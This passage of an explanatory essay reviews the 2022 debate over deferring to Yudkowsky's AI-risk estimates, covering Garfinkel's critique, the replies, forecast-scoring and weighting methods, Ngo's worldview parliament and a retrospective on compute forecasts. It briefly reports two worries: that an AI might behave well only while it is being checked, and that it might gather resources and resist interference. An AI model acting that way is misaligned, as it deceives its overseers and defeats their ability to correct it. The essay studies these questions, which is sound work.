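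In the replies, Yudkowsky claimed one success. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three more years, which implied that it would shorten again. Within a month it had shortened again by about the same amount. Another user answered that most people on Metaculus would also have predicted a five-year shift at some point in the next three years. Yudkowsky had one forecast that met Jotto's standard, a bet with Christiano on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% and Christiano put it at 8%. Christiano wrote that he would rather have bet on more central questions.

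Yudkowsky set out his reasons for despair in June, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which he called a poorly organized list of rants. He sets a low bar for safety and would accept an AI that performs some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people. He argues that most of the danger comes from having only one try. Researchers normally learn from their failures, but they couldn't learn from one that killed everybody, and some problems may not appear until the AI is dangerous. For example, an AI might deliberately behave well while its programmers are checking it. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

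The list contains less about takeoff. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and concludes that nobody should count on AI to pause near human level and leave time to react. This is a good reason to doubt that human ability is a ceiling. But Go is one game with exact rules, and a jump in one skill doesn't show that AI as a whole will go from unimpressive to overwhelming in days. The argument about having one try also applies to a takeoff of several years, though less strongly.

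Garfinkel published his post on 19 June, and Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky the same day. Christiano agreed that the danger was serious and might be close, but disagreed about takeoff, among other things. He expected AI's ability to improve itself to grow gradually, so that AI would already be speeding up human research before any system could overpower humanity. Richard Ngo told people to read Christiano's post instead of Garfinkel's. Garfinkel agreed that Christiano's was more useful, but thought that non-experts will always form their views partly by deferring, so they need to know about track records as well as arguments.

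### Was the reaction deference?

A few years earlier, Garfinkel had read old white papers and mailing lists and decided that Yudkowsky's record was worse than its reputation. He made some notes but took them no further until the reaction to "Death with Dignity" persuaded him to publish. The essay had badly shaken some readers, and one wrote that it had brought them to tears. Yet it contained no substantial new arguments for its estimate. Garfinkel couldn't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as large an effect, and he concluded that people were reacting to the fact that Yudkowsky believed the estimate.

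This would be close to an ideal case for telling deference from persuasion if Yudkowsky had announced an opinion without giving reasons, but a commenter on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* objected that he had already given them. In late 2021, MIRI had published hundreds of thousands of words of conversations in which he explained why he thought alignment was so hard. Another commenter doubted that many people had read these conversations, because they are very long and have no summaries. This commenter also thought that people might read arguments on both sides and then defer to Yudkowsky on how to weigh them, perhaps because of his status or his emotive writing.

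Neither explanation fits the conversations well. If people already knew Yudkowsky's estimate, hearing it again shouldn't have changed the minds of even those who deferred to him. The essay probably had the most effect on people who hadn't known how pessimistic he was, or who had known but not taken it in. Some of them may have been upset without changing their estimates, since a person who already thought the chance of catastrophe was 50% could easily cry over an essay about it.

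*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, is similarly hard to interpret. It begins by listing Yudkowsky's claims, including that humanity is very likely doomed, then assumes this is true and argues only that "dying with dignity" is a depressing and demotivating way to think about it. The writer may have deferred to Yudkowsky, reached the same conclusion independently, or just wanted to argue about one thing at a time. Nobody asked readers for their estimates before and after 1 April, so Garfinkel's inference is plausible but hard to check.

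### The thesis and the six examples

Garfinkel argued that people estimating AI risk shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other smart person who has studied the subject for a long time, though he thought Yudkowsky's arguments were well worth reading. For example, if ten such people put the chance of catastrophe at 20% on average and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, weighting all eleven equally gives about 27%, while giving Yudkowsky half of the total weight gives about 60%.

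Garfinkel's own estimate was in the low to middle single digits for this century. He worried that people who believed a much higher number without good reason would neglect other risks, suffer needless anxiety, and make the community look like a cult. He gave six examples to show that Yudkowsky tended towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

| Example | Subject | Status in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
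| Nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction as the default result (1999) | Another technology | Wrong |
| His institute's AI surpasses humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 (2001) | AI timelines | Wrong |
| One small project takes off suddenly, on little computing power (2008) | Takeoff | Contested |
| The early arguments for AI risk are close to decisive | Catastrophe | Contested |
| Coherence arguments strongly support AI risk (mid-2010s) | Catastrophe | Contested |
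| Yudkowsky hasn't publicly taken his mistakes into account | His judgement | Contested |

The nanotechnology forecast comes from an essay that Yudkowsky last revised when he was about twenty. He guessed that machines able to build things atom by atom would arrive no later than 2010, though he believed Eric Drexler, the best-known theorist in the field, was predicting 2013. He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. According to Garfinkel, this was a major reason for founding the institute that became MIRI.

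In 2001, the institute's best guess was that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020. In the next sentence, which Garfinkel didn't quote, the institute called this "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought the dates sounded like a 70% interval, in which case missing it was a fairly ordinary error. The institute was also developing a programming language called Flare, with which it expected to solve problems that people couldn't realistically solve in any other language. The boasts about Flare are harder to defend, though Garfinkel wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had written them.

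Both failed predictions were about when a technology would arrive. They are a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates, at least the early ones, but only indirect evidence about his views on takeoff speed.

Of the six claims, only the 2008 one is about takeoff, and Garfinkel expected it to turn out wrong. Christiano had assessed the old debate in more detail a few weeks earlier, in the discussion of Jotto's post. He thought Hanson's timeline of about 300 years looked crazy and that Yudkowsky had been right to expect more from general methods than from specialized ones. Another user added that Hanson had expected AI to use Cyc, the hand-built database of common sense, well before it could use ordinary human writing. But Christiano thought Hanson had been closer to right on whether a small group could suddenly take over the world. AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts whose results depended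 mostly on scale and engineering. Someone objected that OpenAI had only about thirty employees when it released the language model GPT-2. Christiano replied that fewer than ten people had built GPT-2, and that it was very far from taking over the world.

In 2022, some of Yudkowsky's defenders still expected a sudden takeoff, so they saw this example as a point of disagreement rather than a mistake on his part. One argued that two facts were enough to make a fast takeoff very likely: general intelligence has been extremely powerful in the past, and human thinking is full of obvious flaws. These facts suggest that AI could far surpass humans, but they would be equally true if that took ten years, and they don't show that one project would leave the others behind.

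Yudkowsky remembered putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50% in the early days, which Garfinkel considered far higher than his arguments could support. A defender who put the chance above 50% himself thought Yudkowsky had, if anything, been underconfident. The defender also denied that the arguments had ever needed a takeoff of days, saying that one lasting a few years would be dangerous enough. Garfinkel answered that *Superintelligence* spends two chapters on fast takeoff and the power it would give one project before discussing what an AI might want. Both could be right, since there may be a good argument for AI risk that doesn't need a fast takeoff, but readers in 2010 could only judge the arguments available at the time.

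Coherence arguments start from the observation that inconsistent preferences cost money. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. They will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. They end up with a banana again, but have lost three pennies. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximizing the expected value of some score. The worry is that a very capable AI would avoid such losses and therefore act like a maximizer, gathering resources and resisting interference almost regardless of its goal.

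Rohin Shah had objected that the theorem alone can't predict that an AI will seek power, because any behaviour maximizes some score. For instance, a score could award a point for doing exactly what the AI did and nothing for anything else. Garfinkel found this objection convincing. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never claimed the theorem was enough by itself, and that competition would favour AIs that pursue goals efficiently.

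Garfinkel overstated the complaint that Yudkowsky hadn't acknowledged his record. Yudkowsky told readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. In his 2021 essay against Bio Anchors, he had also quoted his own 1999 forecast of AI in 2020 and a nanotechnology war before 2015. He excused it partly by noting that almost nobody put probability distributions on such things in 1999. He still believed the three contested claims, so he could hardly have apologized for them. But Garfinkel also wanted to know what Yudkowsky had learned from expecting one technology to kill everyone and how he had applied that to the next, and the 2021 essay does little to answer that.

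### What a list of mistakes can show

Garfinkel wrote in a heading that his examples were cherry-picked, and he said a full review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he himself could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism.

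A list of mistakes is hard to interpret without knowing how many predictions it was drawn from. A perfectly calibrated person who makes a hundred predictions at 90% confidence will get about ten wrong, so a list of six of those errors would not show poor calibration, but six errors in only eight predictions would be damning. Nobody can do this calculation for Yudkowsky because he rarely gave probabilities. Jotto complained about this, and it also limits Garfinkel's case, because nobody can measure how bad Yudkowsky's record is without a way to score it.

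Yudkowsky's age is another reason to discount the clearest mistakes. He wrote most of the nanotechnology essay at seventeen and finished it at about twenty. One commenter compared citing it to digging up a high-school essay about communism. Garfinkel disagreed, saying that few students decide a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organization to prevent it, and that the belief closely resembled what Yudkowsky was predicting about AI in 2022. Another commenter admired Yudkowsky for acting on an unusual belief rather than holding it and doing nothing.

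Garfinkel is right that the resemblance matters. Yudkowsky was nearly certain at forty-two that AI would kill everyone, and it's useful to know that he was confident about a different technology at twenty. But one case from so long ago can't support much of a conclusion. Garfinkel later wrote that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and overconfident prediction at each stage of his career, and a commenter pointed out that both clear examples came from the same, very early stage.

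Ngo had a different objection. He thought Yudkowsky was one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He argued that people without embarrassing forecasts have mostly never made big claims. Garfinkel replied that Ngo was defending Yudkowsky as an original thinker, which Garfinkel didn't dispute, but that this didn't mean other people should adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities. He said funders and people choosing careers need to know whether the risk is nearer 5% or 99%. Ngo doubted that many decisions depended on such numbers, and debated this with Shah at length.

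Ngo also worried that this kind of scoring rewards people who defer to others. Some people publish their independent impressions, while others publish all-things-considered views, which are usually closer to everyone else's. Even with the same evidence, the first group will look more extreme and make more memorable mistakes. Readers who then switch to the second group will be deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and the original thinkers will lose influence even though the others depend on them.

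Garfinkel described Yudkowsky as virtually 100% certain of doom. Commenters had heard 99.99% second-hand, but one suspected that this figure left out "miracles", meaning any chance that Yudkowsky's claims were too pessimistic. That commenter guessed that his actual estimate was around 95%. The chance of survival is five hundred times higher if the chance of doom is 95% rather than 99.99%. So some people who deferred to Yudkowsky's estimate may have adopted a number that didn't reflect his all-things-considered view.

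### Do pioneers deserve more weight?

Yudkowsky was among the first people to take AI risk seriously, and several commenters thought this should count for a lot. One argued that from about 2004 to 2014 Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to listen to on AI, including takeoff speeds, timelines, technical alignment and the chance of doom, and that he had probably been among the ten best since. But the commenter later added that Bostrom had probably been slightly better over the whole period, and that Yudkowsky had always been overconfident. He advised people to move towards Yudkowsky's estimates without adopting them.

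Garfinkel accepted that pioneers deserve some extra weight, if only because they have had longer to think. But he didn't think the first person to take the lab-leak theory of covid seriously must now be the best judge of whether it's true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some were first because they were too confident. Suppose a hundred people consider a new danger in private, the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and their estimates range from 2% to 60%. The person at 60% is the most likely to found an institute, even though that estimate is three times too high. The institute may well do a lot of good, since 20% is still a serious risk.

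People who became concerned about AI later have also shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel gave the example of Karnofsky, who had publicly dismissed much of the concern about AI and later wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong.

Ngo observed that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views. Garfinkel suspected that many of them had done so out of deference, and if he was right, the shift is much weaker evidence in Yudkowsky's favour.

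Another commenter cited Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, as a second very capable person who had joined the field later and shared Yudkowsky's pessimism. Someone replied that MIRI probably wouldn't have made Soares director if he hadn't shared it. Soares may still have good reasons of his own, but a reader who treats the two men as fully independent sources is probably double counting.

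Several people had also mentioned how much good Yudkowsky had done by getting others to work on the problem. Garfinkel thought this was irrelevant to whether Yudkowsky's estimates were accurate. He imagined a case in which Yudkowsky published nothing he wrote, but a freak magnetic storm planted the same ideas in his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence on the world, but his beliefs would be just as reliable. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had chosen to publish because he thought the subject was important, and that he was right about that. This is a reason to trust his judgment about which questions matter, but a much weaker reason to trust his answers.

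### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel had warned in the original post that there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something, and he later posted a long list of reflections. He conceded that he hadn't properly supported his main claim. He had set Yudkowsky's experience and originality against a list of bad predictions and asserted that the two at least cancelled out, without explaining how to weigh them. He now thought he should have either defended this explicitly or presented the post as just some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

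He also said he had first meant to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his life. He had picked the examples that came to mind, then realized he couldn't show they were representative. A proper review would have taken more time than he wanted to spend, so he dropped the broader claim, kept the examples and labelled them cherry-picked. After reading the replies, he thought he might remove the example about coherence arguments.

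He narrowed his claim about takeoff, saying that it had been unreasonable in the early or middle 2000s to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because nobody had yet answered many of the possible arguments for a slow one. He pointed out that he wasn't claiming there was a consensus against fast takeoff in 2022. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, since that confidence could have been unreasonable even if takeoff turns out to be fast.

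Garfinkel still thought that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions, that deference to him had a large effect on people's views, and that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public. He also thought that if the community was wrong to expect doom, the belief could do real harm, including a small chance of leading somebody to do something drastic. Ngo thought the reflections pointed to a better post, which would have said that people were overreacting to "Death with Dignity" and explained where Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. He thought the actual post amounted to telling people to take Yudkowsky less seriously, which made it partly a dispute about status.

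### Did Yudkowsky invite deference?

Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky hadn't asked anyone to defer to him. Yudkowsky had spent years publishing his reasoning so that people could judge it for themselves, and had often warned against deferring too much. In the June list, he wrote that the field needed people who could have written such a list unprompted, rather than just agree with his after reading it. He also wrote that some of his analysis was certainly mistaken. He thought humanity would die if progress depended on everyone following him.

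But his style may have worked against this advice. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, later charged that Yudkowsky's confident manner had invited the deference he complained about. The June list gives this some support. Yudkowsky writes there that anyone who thinks he is asking for a stricter kind of alignment than he is "has failed at reading comprehension". A newcomer who isn't sure she has understood the argument will probably be slower to object after reading that. She may also take his confidence as a sign that he has answers to objections he doesn't discuss.

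Outsiders continued to see Yudkowsky as the person to argue with. Three and a half years after "Death with Dignity", Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered critics of their AI company, Mechanize, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument or text to respond to, but did have "a central figure: Eliezer Yudkowsky".

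## How to turn a track record into a weight

Garfinkel admitted that he hadn't explained how to weigh Yudkowsky's experience against his mistakes. People who want to do this systematically usually score each source's past forecasts and use the scores to set deference weights, meaning how much influence each source gets. They then average the sources' current probabilities using these weights.

### Scoring and averaging

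The simplest average is linear. If n people give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the combined probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Splitting the difference between two people means giving each a weight of one half.

A scoring rule converts a probability and an outcome into a number. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so the best possible score is zero. A forecaster who puts 99% on a claim scores about -0.01 if it is true and about -4.6 if it is false, because she then gave 1% to what happened. Another common rule is the Brier score, where lower is better. It squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

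Suppose four people forecast the same ten claims and nine of the claims come true.

| Probability given to every claim | Log score per true claim | Log score for the false claim | Log total | Brier total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −4.70 | 0.98 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −3.25 | 0.90 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −3.62 | 1.00 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −6.93 | 2.50 |

On the logarithmic score, the person who said 99% does worse than the person who said 80%. She scores about 0.2 higher than he does on every true claim but 3 lower on the false one, so she needs fifteen true claims to make up for one false one. On the Brier score, she does slightly better than he does. A false claim given 99.99% lowers the logarithmic score by 9.2, and one given 100% lowers it by an infinite amount, so no later success can make up for it.

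One way to turn scores into weights is a Bayesian method that starts everyone with equal weight and, after each outcome, multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to it. If the only two sources are the people who said 99% and 90%, the one who said 99% has 70% of the weight after nine true claims, but only 19% after the false one. A single miss at 99% would matter much less among hundreds of forecasts, but the people who write about takeoff have seldom given probabilities for anything that has since been settled. No forecasts about takeoff itself have been settled, so any score has to come from other subjects, such as Yudkowsky's early dates for nanotechnology.

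### What Ngo and Shah disagreed about

In the replies to Garfinkel's post, Richard Ngo argued that this method measured the wrong thing, because people should defer mainly on which ideas to take seriously. He thought originality and coherence matter more for that than calibration (how closely someone's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen). Rohin Shah thought this was too focused on researchers, and that funders and others who have to make decisions now do need the probabilities. They were discussing the chance of catastrophe and the value of various projects, not takeoff speed.

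Ngo asked readers to suppose that Yudkowsky's probabilities for his biggest claims were twice as high as they should be, even where he was 90% confident. This would ruin Yudkowsky's score. But Ngo argued that in a field like AI alignment, overrating a project by a factor of two will rarely change a grantmaker's decision, since her other estimates are much rougher than that. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that in nuclear policy, for example, every available strategy might make war more likely or make it worse, so a factor of two can decide whether a grant does good or harm.

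Shah answered with the example of a funder choosing between AI and biosecurity. Work to stop a pandemic from causing human extinction matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, the figure attributed second-hand to Yudkowsky, this work is worth a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth if AI posed no danger. At 50%, it is worth half.

Ngo replied that it makes no sense to borrow one number from Yudkowsky and ignore the rest of what he believes. Someone that sure of doom presumably also thinks money can do very little about AI, so his estimate doesn't show that the funder should move her biosecurity budget to AI. Ngo suggested assuming that Yudkowsky is about twice as confident as he should be, and giving the corrected version of his views around 30% of the weight.

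He worked through the effect for another of Shah's examples, a hypothetical organization that would help Yudkowsky get more work done. Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. He supposed that Yudkowsky thinks this is 90% likely, while Ngo and everyone else think it is 10% likely. Ignoring Yudkowsky gives a value of 0.1. Halving his 90% and giving him 30% of the weight gives

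0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The organization is then worth about twice as much, which Ngo considered a small difference. Shah called this "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". He had guessed that Yudkowsky would rate the organization a thousand times more important than all other alignment work, while Shah would rate it ten to a hundred times less important. Those ratings differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever made such a large claim.

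Ngo and Shah got such different results partly because they compared different quantities. Ngo averaged the probability that Yudkowsky is right, and assumed that everyone agrees on how valuable the organization would be in that case. A probability can't exceed 100%, so even complete deference to someone who was certain would raise a probability of 0.1 only tenfold. Shah compared estimates of how much good a project does, which have no upper limit.

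Shah was also comparing complete deference with none, and partial deference has a much smaller effect in the biosecurity example. If a funder gives 30% of the weight to Yudkowsky's supposed 99.99% chance of doom and the rest to a 50% chance, she gets a 35% chance of survival, so biosecurity work is worth 35% of its full value instead of 50%. Even if she gives Yudkowsky 90% of the weight, it is still worth about 5%. The reduction gets close to ten-thousandfold only if she ignores everyone else.

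A source who claims enormous benefits can move a linear average much further than one who thinks a project is worthless. If a person with 30% of the weight expects a project to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and everyone else expects it to achieve nothing, the average is a cut of three points. There is no limit to how far that person could raise the project's estimated value by claiming larger benefits, whereas a person with the same weight who thinks it is worthless can lower the estimate by at most 30%.

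Ngo and Shah disagreed less once Shah understood that Ngo wanted to divide resources instead of averaging probabilities. Shah restated the idea as choosing a panel of people, giving each a weight, and spending that share of the resources on the policies that person recommends. He thought this was reasonable and agreed that most of his calculations didn't apply to it. But he thought it still mattered whether people were giving Yudkowsky too much weight, because reducing someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget. Ngo said he had always agreed that deference matters for people making decisions now.

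They never agreed on how to set the weights. Both thought the ideal measure was how well a person's advice had worked, or would have worked, in the past. They gave rough marks out of ten to this measure and to possible substitutes.

| Evidence about a source | Easy to assess (Shah) | Predicts future impact (Shah) | Predicts future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
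| Coherence | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Results of past advice | 1 | 7 | no mark given |

Shah gave coherence less weight because almost everyone people consider deferring to is coherent, and so are many popular science books that are wrong. Ngo thought that experts become much less coherent as soon as they leave their usual subject, such as when machine learning researchers talk about AGI. He also thought past advice was easier to judge than Shah did. He argued that Yudkowsky's main effect was to get people to start technical work on alignment much earlier, which he and Shah both considered good.

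Shah thought Yudkowsky's effect had probably been positive too, but he wasn't sure how many people would have started this work without Yudkowsky. He had also heard several machine learning researchers dismiss the whole subject as crazy stuff from Yudkowsky. Advice about takeoff is even harder to judge, because nobody knows yet whether preparing for a sudden takeoff was worthwhile.

### Dividing resources instead of averaging beliefs

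The following month, Ngo set out his alternative in full in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). A worldview here is a connected set of beliefs from which a thinker draws predictions and advice. Ngo's main objection to averaging is that it loses the connections between one person's answers to different questions.

His example is a student considering applying to MIT. One adviser thinks she will very likely get in but would very likely regret going. The other thinks she has almost no chance of getting in but would be very happy there. Both would tell her not to put much effort into the application.

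Suppose the first adviser puts her chance of admission at 90% and her chance of being happy at MIT at 10%, while the second says 5% and 90%. Her chance of getting in and being happy is 9% according to the first adviser and 4.5% according to the second. If she averages their answers separately, she gets a 47.5% chance of admission and a 50% chance of being happy, which multiply to about 24% and make applying look much better than either adviser believes it is.

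The same thing can happen with takeoff. One source may expect a fast takeoff and think that early safety work is nearly useless. Another may expect a slow takeoff but think that early safety work would help a lot if takeoff were fast. Someone who averages their views question by question will conclude that there is a fair chance of a fast takeoff in which early safety work is fairly useful, and may spend heavily on that work even though neither source recommends it.

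The student could avoid the problem by averaging only the final figures, 9% and 4.5%. Ngo considers this reply but thinks people mostly average belief by belief. He also thinks final figures are hard to compare when the advisers value different things. If one adviser believes something of almost infinite value is at stake, that adviser's figures will dominate the average, however small their weight.

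Ngo instead proposes making a separate plan for each worldview and then combining the plans. He pictures a parliament where each worldview has a delegate, whose number of votes depends on how useful that worldview's advice seems. Delegates use their votes on the decisions they care about most and give way on the others. When the decision is about money, each delegate can control part of the budget. Half a budget usually achieves much more than half of what the whole would, because each delegate funds the best projects first. Open Philanthropy had already made a similar case for dividing its grants among worldviews when it is very uncertain which is right and each extra dollar does much less good than the last.

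Overconfidence matters less under this approach. Someone who is 90% sure that a dangerous technology is ten years away will probably recommend the same work as someone who is 50% sure. A person who never believes extreme claims will have an excellent forecasting record, but Ngo points out that one or two misses can outweigh all the benefit of listening to that person, because the biggest opportunities tend to come from extreme claims that are true.

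One difficulty Ngo acknowledges is that some choices can't be divided, such as whether to turn left or right. He thinks this is mostly a problem in toy examples, because real life nearly always allows a compromise. But some choices that depend on takeoff speed look indivisible, such as whether a government should stop a particular training run.

Good data on advice are also scarce. A reader who gets advice on a dozen careers but pursues only one never learns how the other eleven would have gone, whereas she could check a dozen predictions. Ngo accepts that people will usually have to judge advisers by their predictions anyway, but he thinks they should give more credit for predictions that were original and right about the direction than for precise calibration.

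Bargaining is the most awkward part. Delegates need to understand each other well to strike good deals, but people defer because they don't have time to understand every worldview. Delegates might also make threats or misrepresent what they care about. Ngo has no formal procedure to prevent this, but he thinks people understand fair compromise well enough to manage in simple cases.

A commenter on LessWrong liked the problem Ngo raised but thought his solution was "totally the wrong direction". The commenter argued that most worldviews are local, meaning that they make strong claims about a few things and hardly any about the rest. A reader can therefore combine two of them fairly easily, since usually only one makes strong claims about a given case. Where they do conflict, she should look at why each has worked elsewhere and which is more likely to fail this time. If she hasn't done that,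 her most accurate belief is that one of them is wrong and she doesn't know which.

Ngo replied that broad worldviews conflict even when neither side knows the details. An environmentalist may know little about the economy and a neoliberal may know little about the environment, but each is confident that the details will prove them right. He added that people sometimes have to act before they can resolve the conflict. By the end, the commenter thought the two of them might not disagree much, because Ngo was also arguing against forcing two worldviews into one all-things-considered probability.

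### How much weight to give yourself

Averaging also gives a person's own opinion very little weight if thousands of other people seem just as trustworthy as she does. Ngo considered this a flaw, but Gregory Lewis embraces it (*In defence of epistemic modesty*, 2017). Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, argues that a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally capable person.

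In Lewis's example, Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. They are equally good at identifying trees, and have told each other all their reasons. An outsider who knew only this would guess 60%, and Lewis thinks that Adam and Beatrice should too. Adam may feel that Beatrice is missing something about the leaves, but she feels the same about him. If he moves back towards 80% because of the leaves, he counts them twice, since they are already the reason for his 80%.

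Lewis would give real experts much more weight than amateurs. He compares people known for being right against the consensus to venture capitalists, because their bold guesses succeed more often than chance would predict but still usually fail. When such a person disputes a consensus, others should become less confident in it without adopting the contrarian's view. If Yudkowsky is this kind of thinker, a reader who had expected a slow takeoff should consider a fast one more likely because of him, but still less likely than not.

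Lewis acknowledges that splitting the difference can fail when people have separate evidence, and gives an extreme example from Hal Finney. Two people are each told how a different one of two coins landed, and both say there is a 50% chance that both coins are heads. Anyone told "tails" would have said 0%, so both people can now be certain that both coins are heads.

Choosing the experts is a bigger problem for takeoff. Lewis notes that in the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful was impossible, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. A modest person who wants to know about takeoff could ask economists, machine learning researchers or the small group of people who write about takeoff, and would get different answers. Lewis admits that deciding between groups of experts soon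 starts to resemble judging the arguments oneself. If that fails too, he recommends having little confidence in any answer.

He also accused effective altruists and rationalists of combining the worst of both approaches. He wrote that they were immodest towards outside experts but that their agreement with a few of their own "thought leaders" approached "fawning obeisance".

Yudkowsky made the opposite case in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same autumn. Lewis had posted his essay on LessWrong as Thrasymachus, and a reader there warned people not to assume that Yudkowsky was attacking only Lewis's strong version of modesty. Yudkowsky thinks people should spend most of their time on the subject itself and some of it on how reliable they and others are. He also thinks they should trust someone more if that person is right more often than expected.

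He learned to do this with a colleague, Anna Salamon. He wanted to write a careful script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, while she wanted to find some volunteers and improvise. She heard his reasons and still disagreed. He went ahead and worked with others on the script for two months, but it failed. He concluded that she was at least as good as he was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and became reluctant to disagree with her after she had heard him out. Deferring to the majority wouldn't have helped him, since there were only two of them, and he thought an outsider comparing their records would have backed him.

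Yudkowsky also argues that nobody is consistently modest. If everyone should average their beliefs with everyone else's, atheists should put the chance that God exists at perhaps 80%. Anyone who refuses is trusting their own reasoning over the majority's. Lewis more or less refuses, and puts the chance at 10%. He discounts most believers because they didn't form their beliefs independently, and philosophers of religion because religious people are more likely to enter the field. These are sensible adjustments, but he needs his own judgement to make them. So a newcomer can't use strong modesty to decide how much weight to give Yudkowsky or Christiano on takeoff until she has made similar judgements about them.

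Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperform everyone else. A commenter pointed to forecasting tournaments, in which careful averages of many forecasts beat almost every individual, and suggested that he enter one. Another replied that the same tournaments had identified people who beat the average participant year after year. Both findings support giving more weight to people with good records. But the tournaments had many short-term questions with known answers, and there is no comparable set of questions about takeoff.

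Ngo was once more sympathetic to Lewis's side. His 2017 blog post *Epistemic modesty* made points very similar to Lewis's, but by 2022 he was writing, in mock Latin, that modesty must be destroyed.

### An invented example

Suppose Priya wants to know whether takeoff will last less than a year on Davidson's measure, the time it takes AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. The numbers here are invented and don't represent any real person's views. A theorist tells her the chance is 90%, a modeller says 20% and an economist says 5%. Her independent impression is 50%. The three advisers have also forecast ten other claims about AI, nine of which came true. The theorist gave each claim a 99% chance, the modeller 90% and the economist 80%.

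| Method | Theorist's weight | Modeller's weight | Economist's weight | Priya's weight | Chance of takeoff in under a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all four as equals | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 41% |
| Bayesian weights from the ten claims | 12% | 52% | 36% | 0% | 23% |
| Halve the theorist's 90%, then give it 30% weight | 30% | 35% | 35% | 0% | 22% |
| The same, without the economist | 46% | 54% | 0% | 0% | 32% |

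Priya leaves out the economist in the last row because his reason has little bearing on her question. He told her he said 5% because firms are slow to adopt new technology, but Davidson's measure doesn't depend on how quickly firms adopt AI. He may still be her best source on when economic growth will speed up. Leaving him out for this reason is the kind of merging that the LessWrong commenter recommended, and it changes her answer more than switching from the Bayesian weights to Ngo's discount does.

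Those two methods give almost the same probability, but they divide a budget very differently. Suppose Priya has $10 million and funds each adviser's plan in proportion to their weight. The theorist's plan, which is to finish as much safety work as possible before takeoff begins, gets $1.2 million with the Bayesian weights and $3 million with Ngo's discount.

She may also face a yes-or-no decision on whether to support a halt to all large training runs. If she thinks a halt is worthwhile only when the chance of such a short takeoff is above 30%, she should support it at 32% or 41% and oppose it at 22% or 23%.

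## How the influential forecasts have fared

Nobody can score a forecast of how long takeoff lasts until a takeoff is over. But Cotra and Davidson also had to predict how fast spending would grow and how fast hardware and algorithms would improve, and researchers have since measured all three. There is now some evidence on the claims made in 2008 too. In 2026, an outside group went into an AI company to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research.

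### A slow rate that two reports shared

Alexander concludes in his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that Cotra got most of the hard parts right. She expected AI to improve mainly because developers would train it with more computation, and she came close on how much they would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Her main error, which Davidson shared, was expecting effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it grew about 10.7-fold. Alexander drew on a 2025 report card on Davidson's model by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data on the years since 2020.

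Most of the gap comes from algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch's data suggest that efficiency tripled each year. She and Davidson also didn't account for the possibility that companies could train models for longer.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 10^23 FLOP. Suppose transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than that, and effective compute grows steadily.

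| Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | 11 | 2031 |

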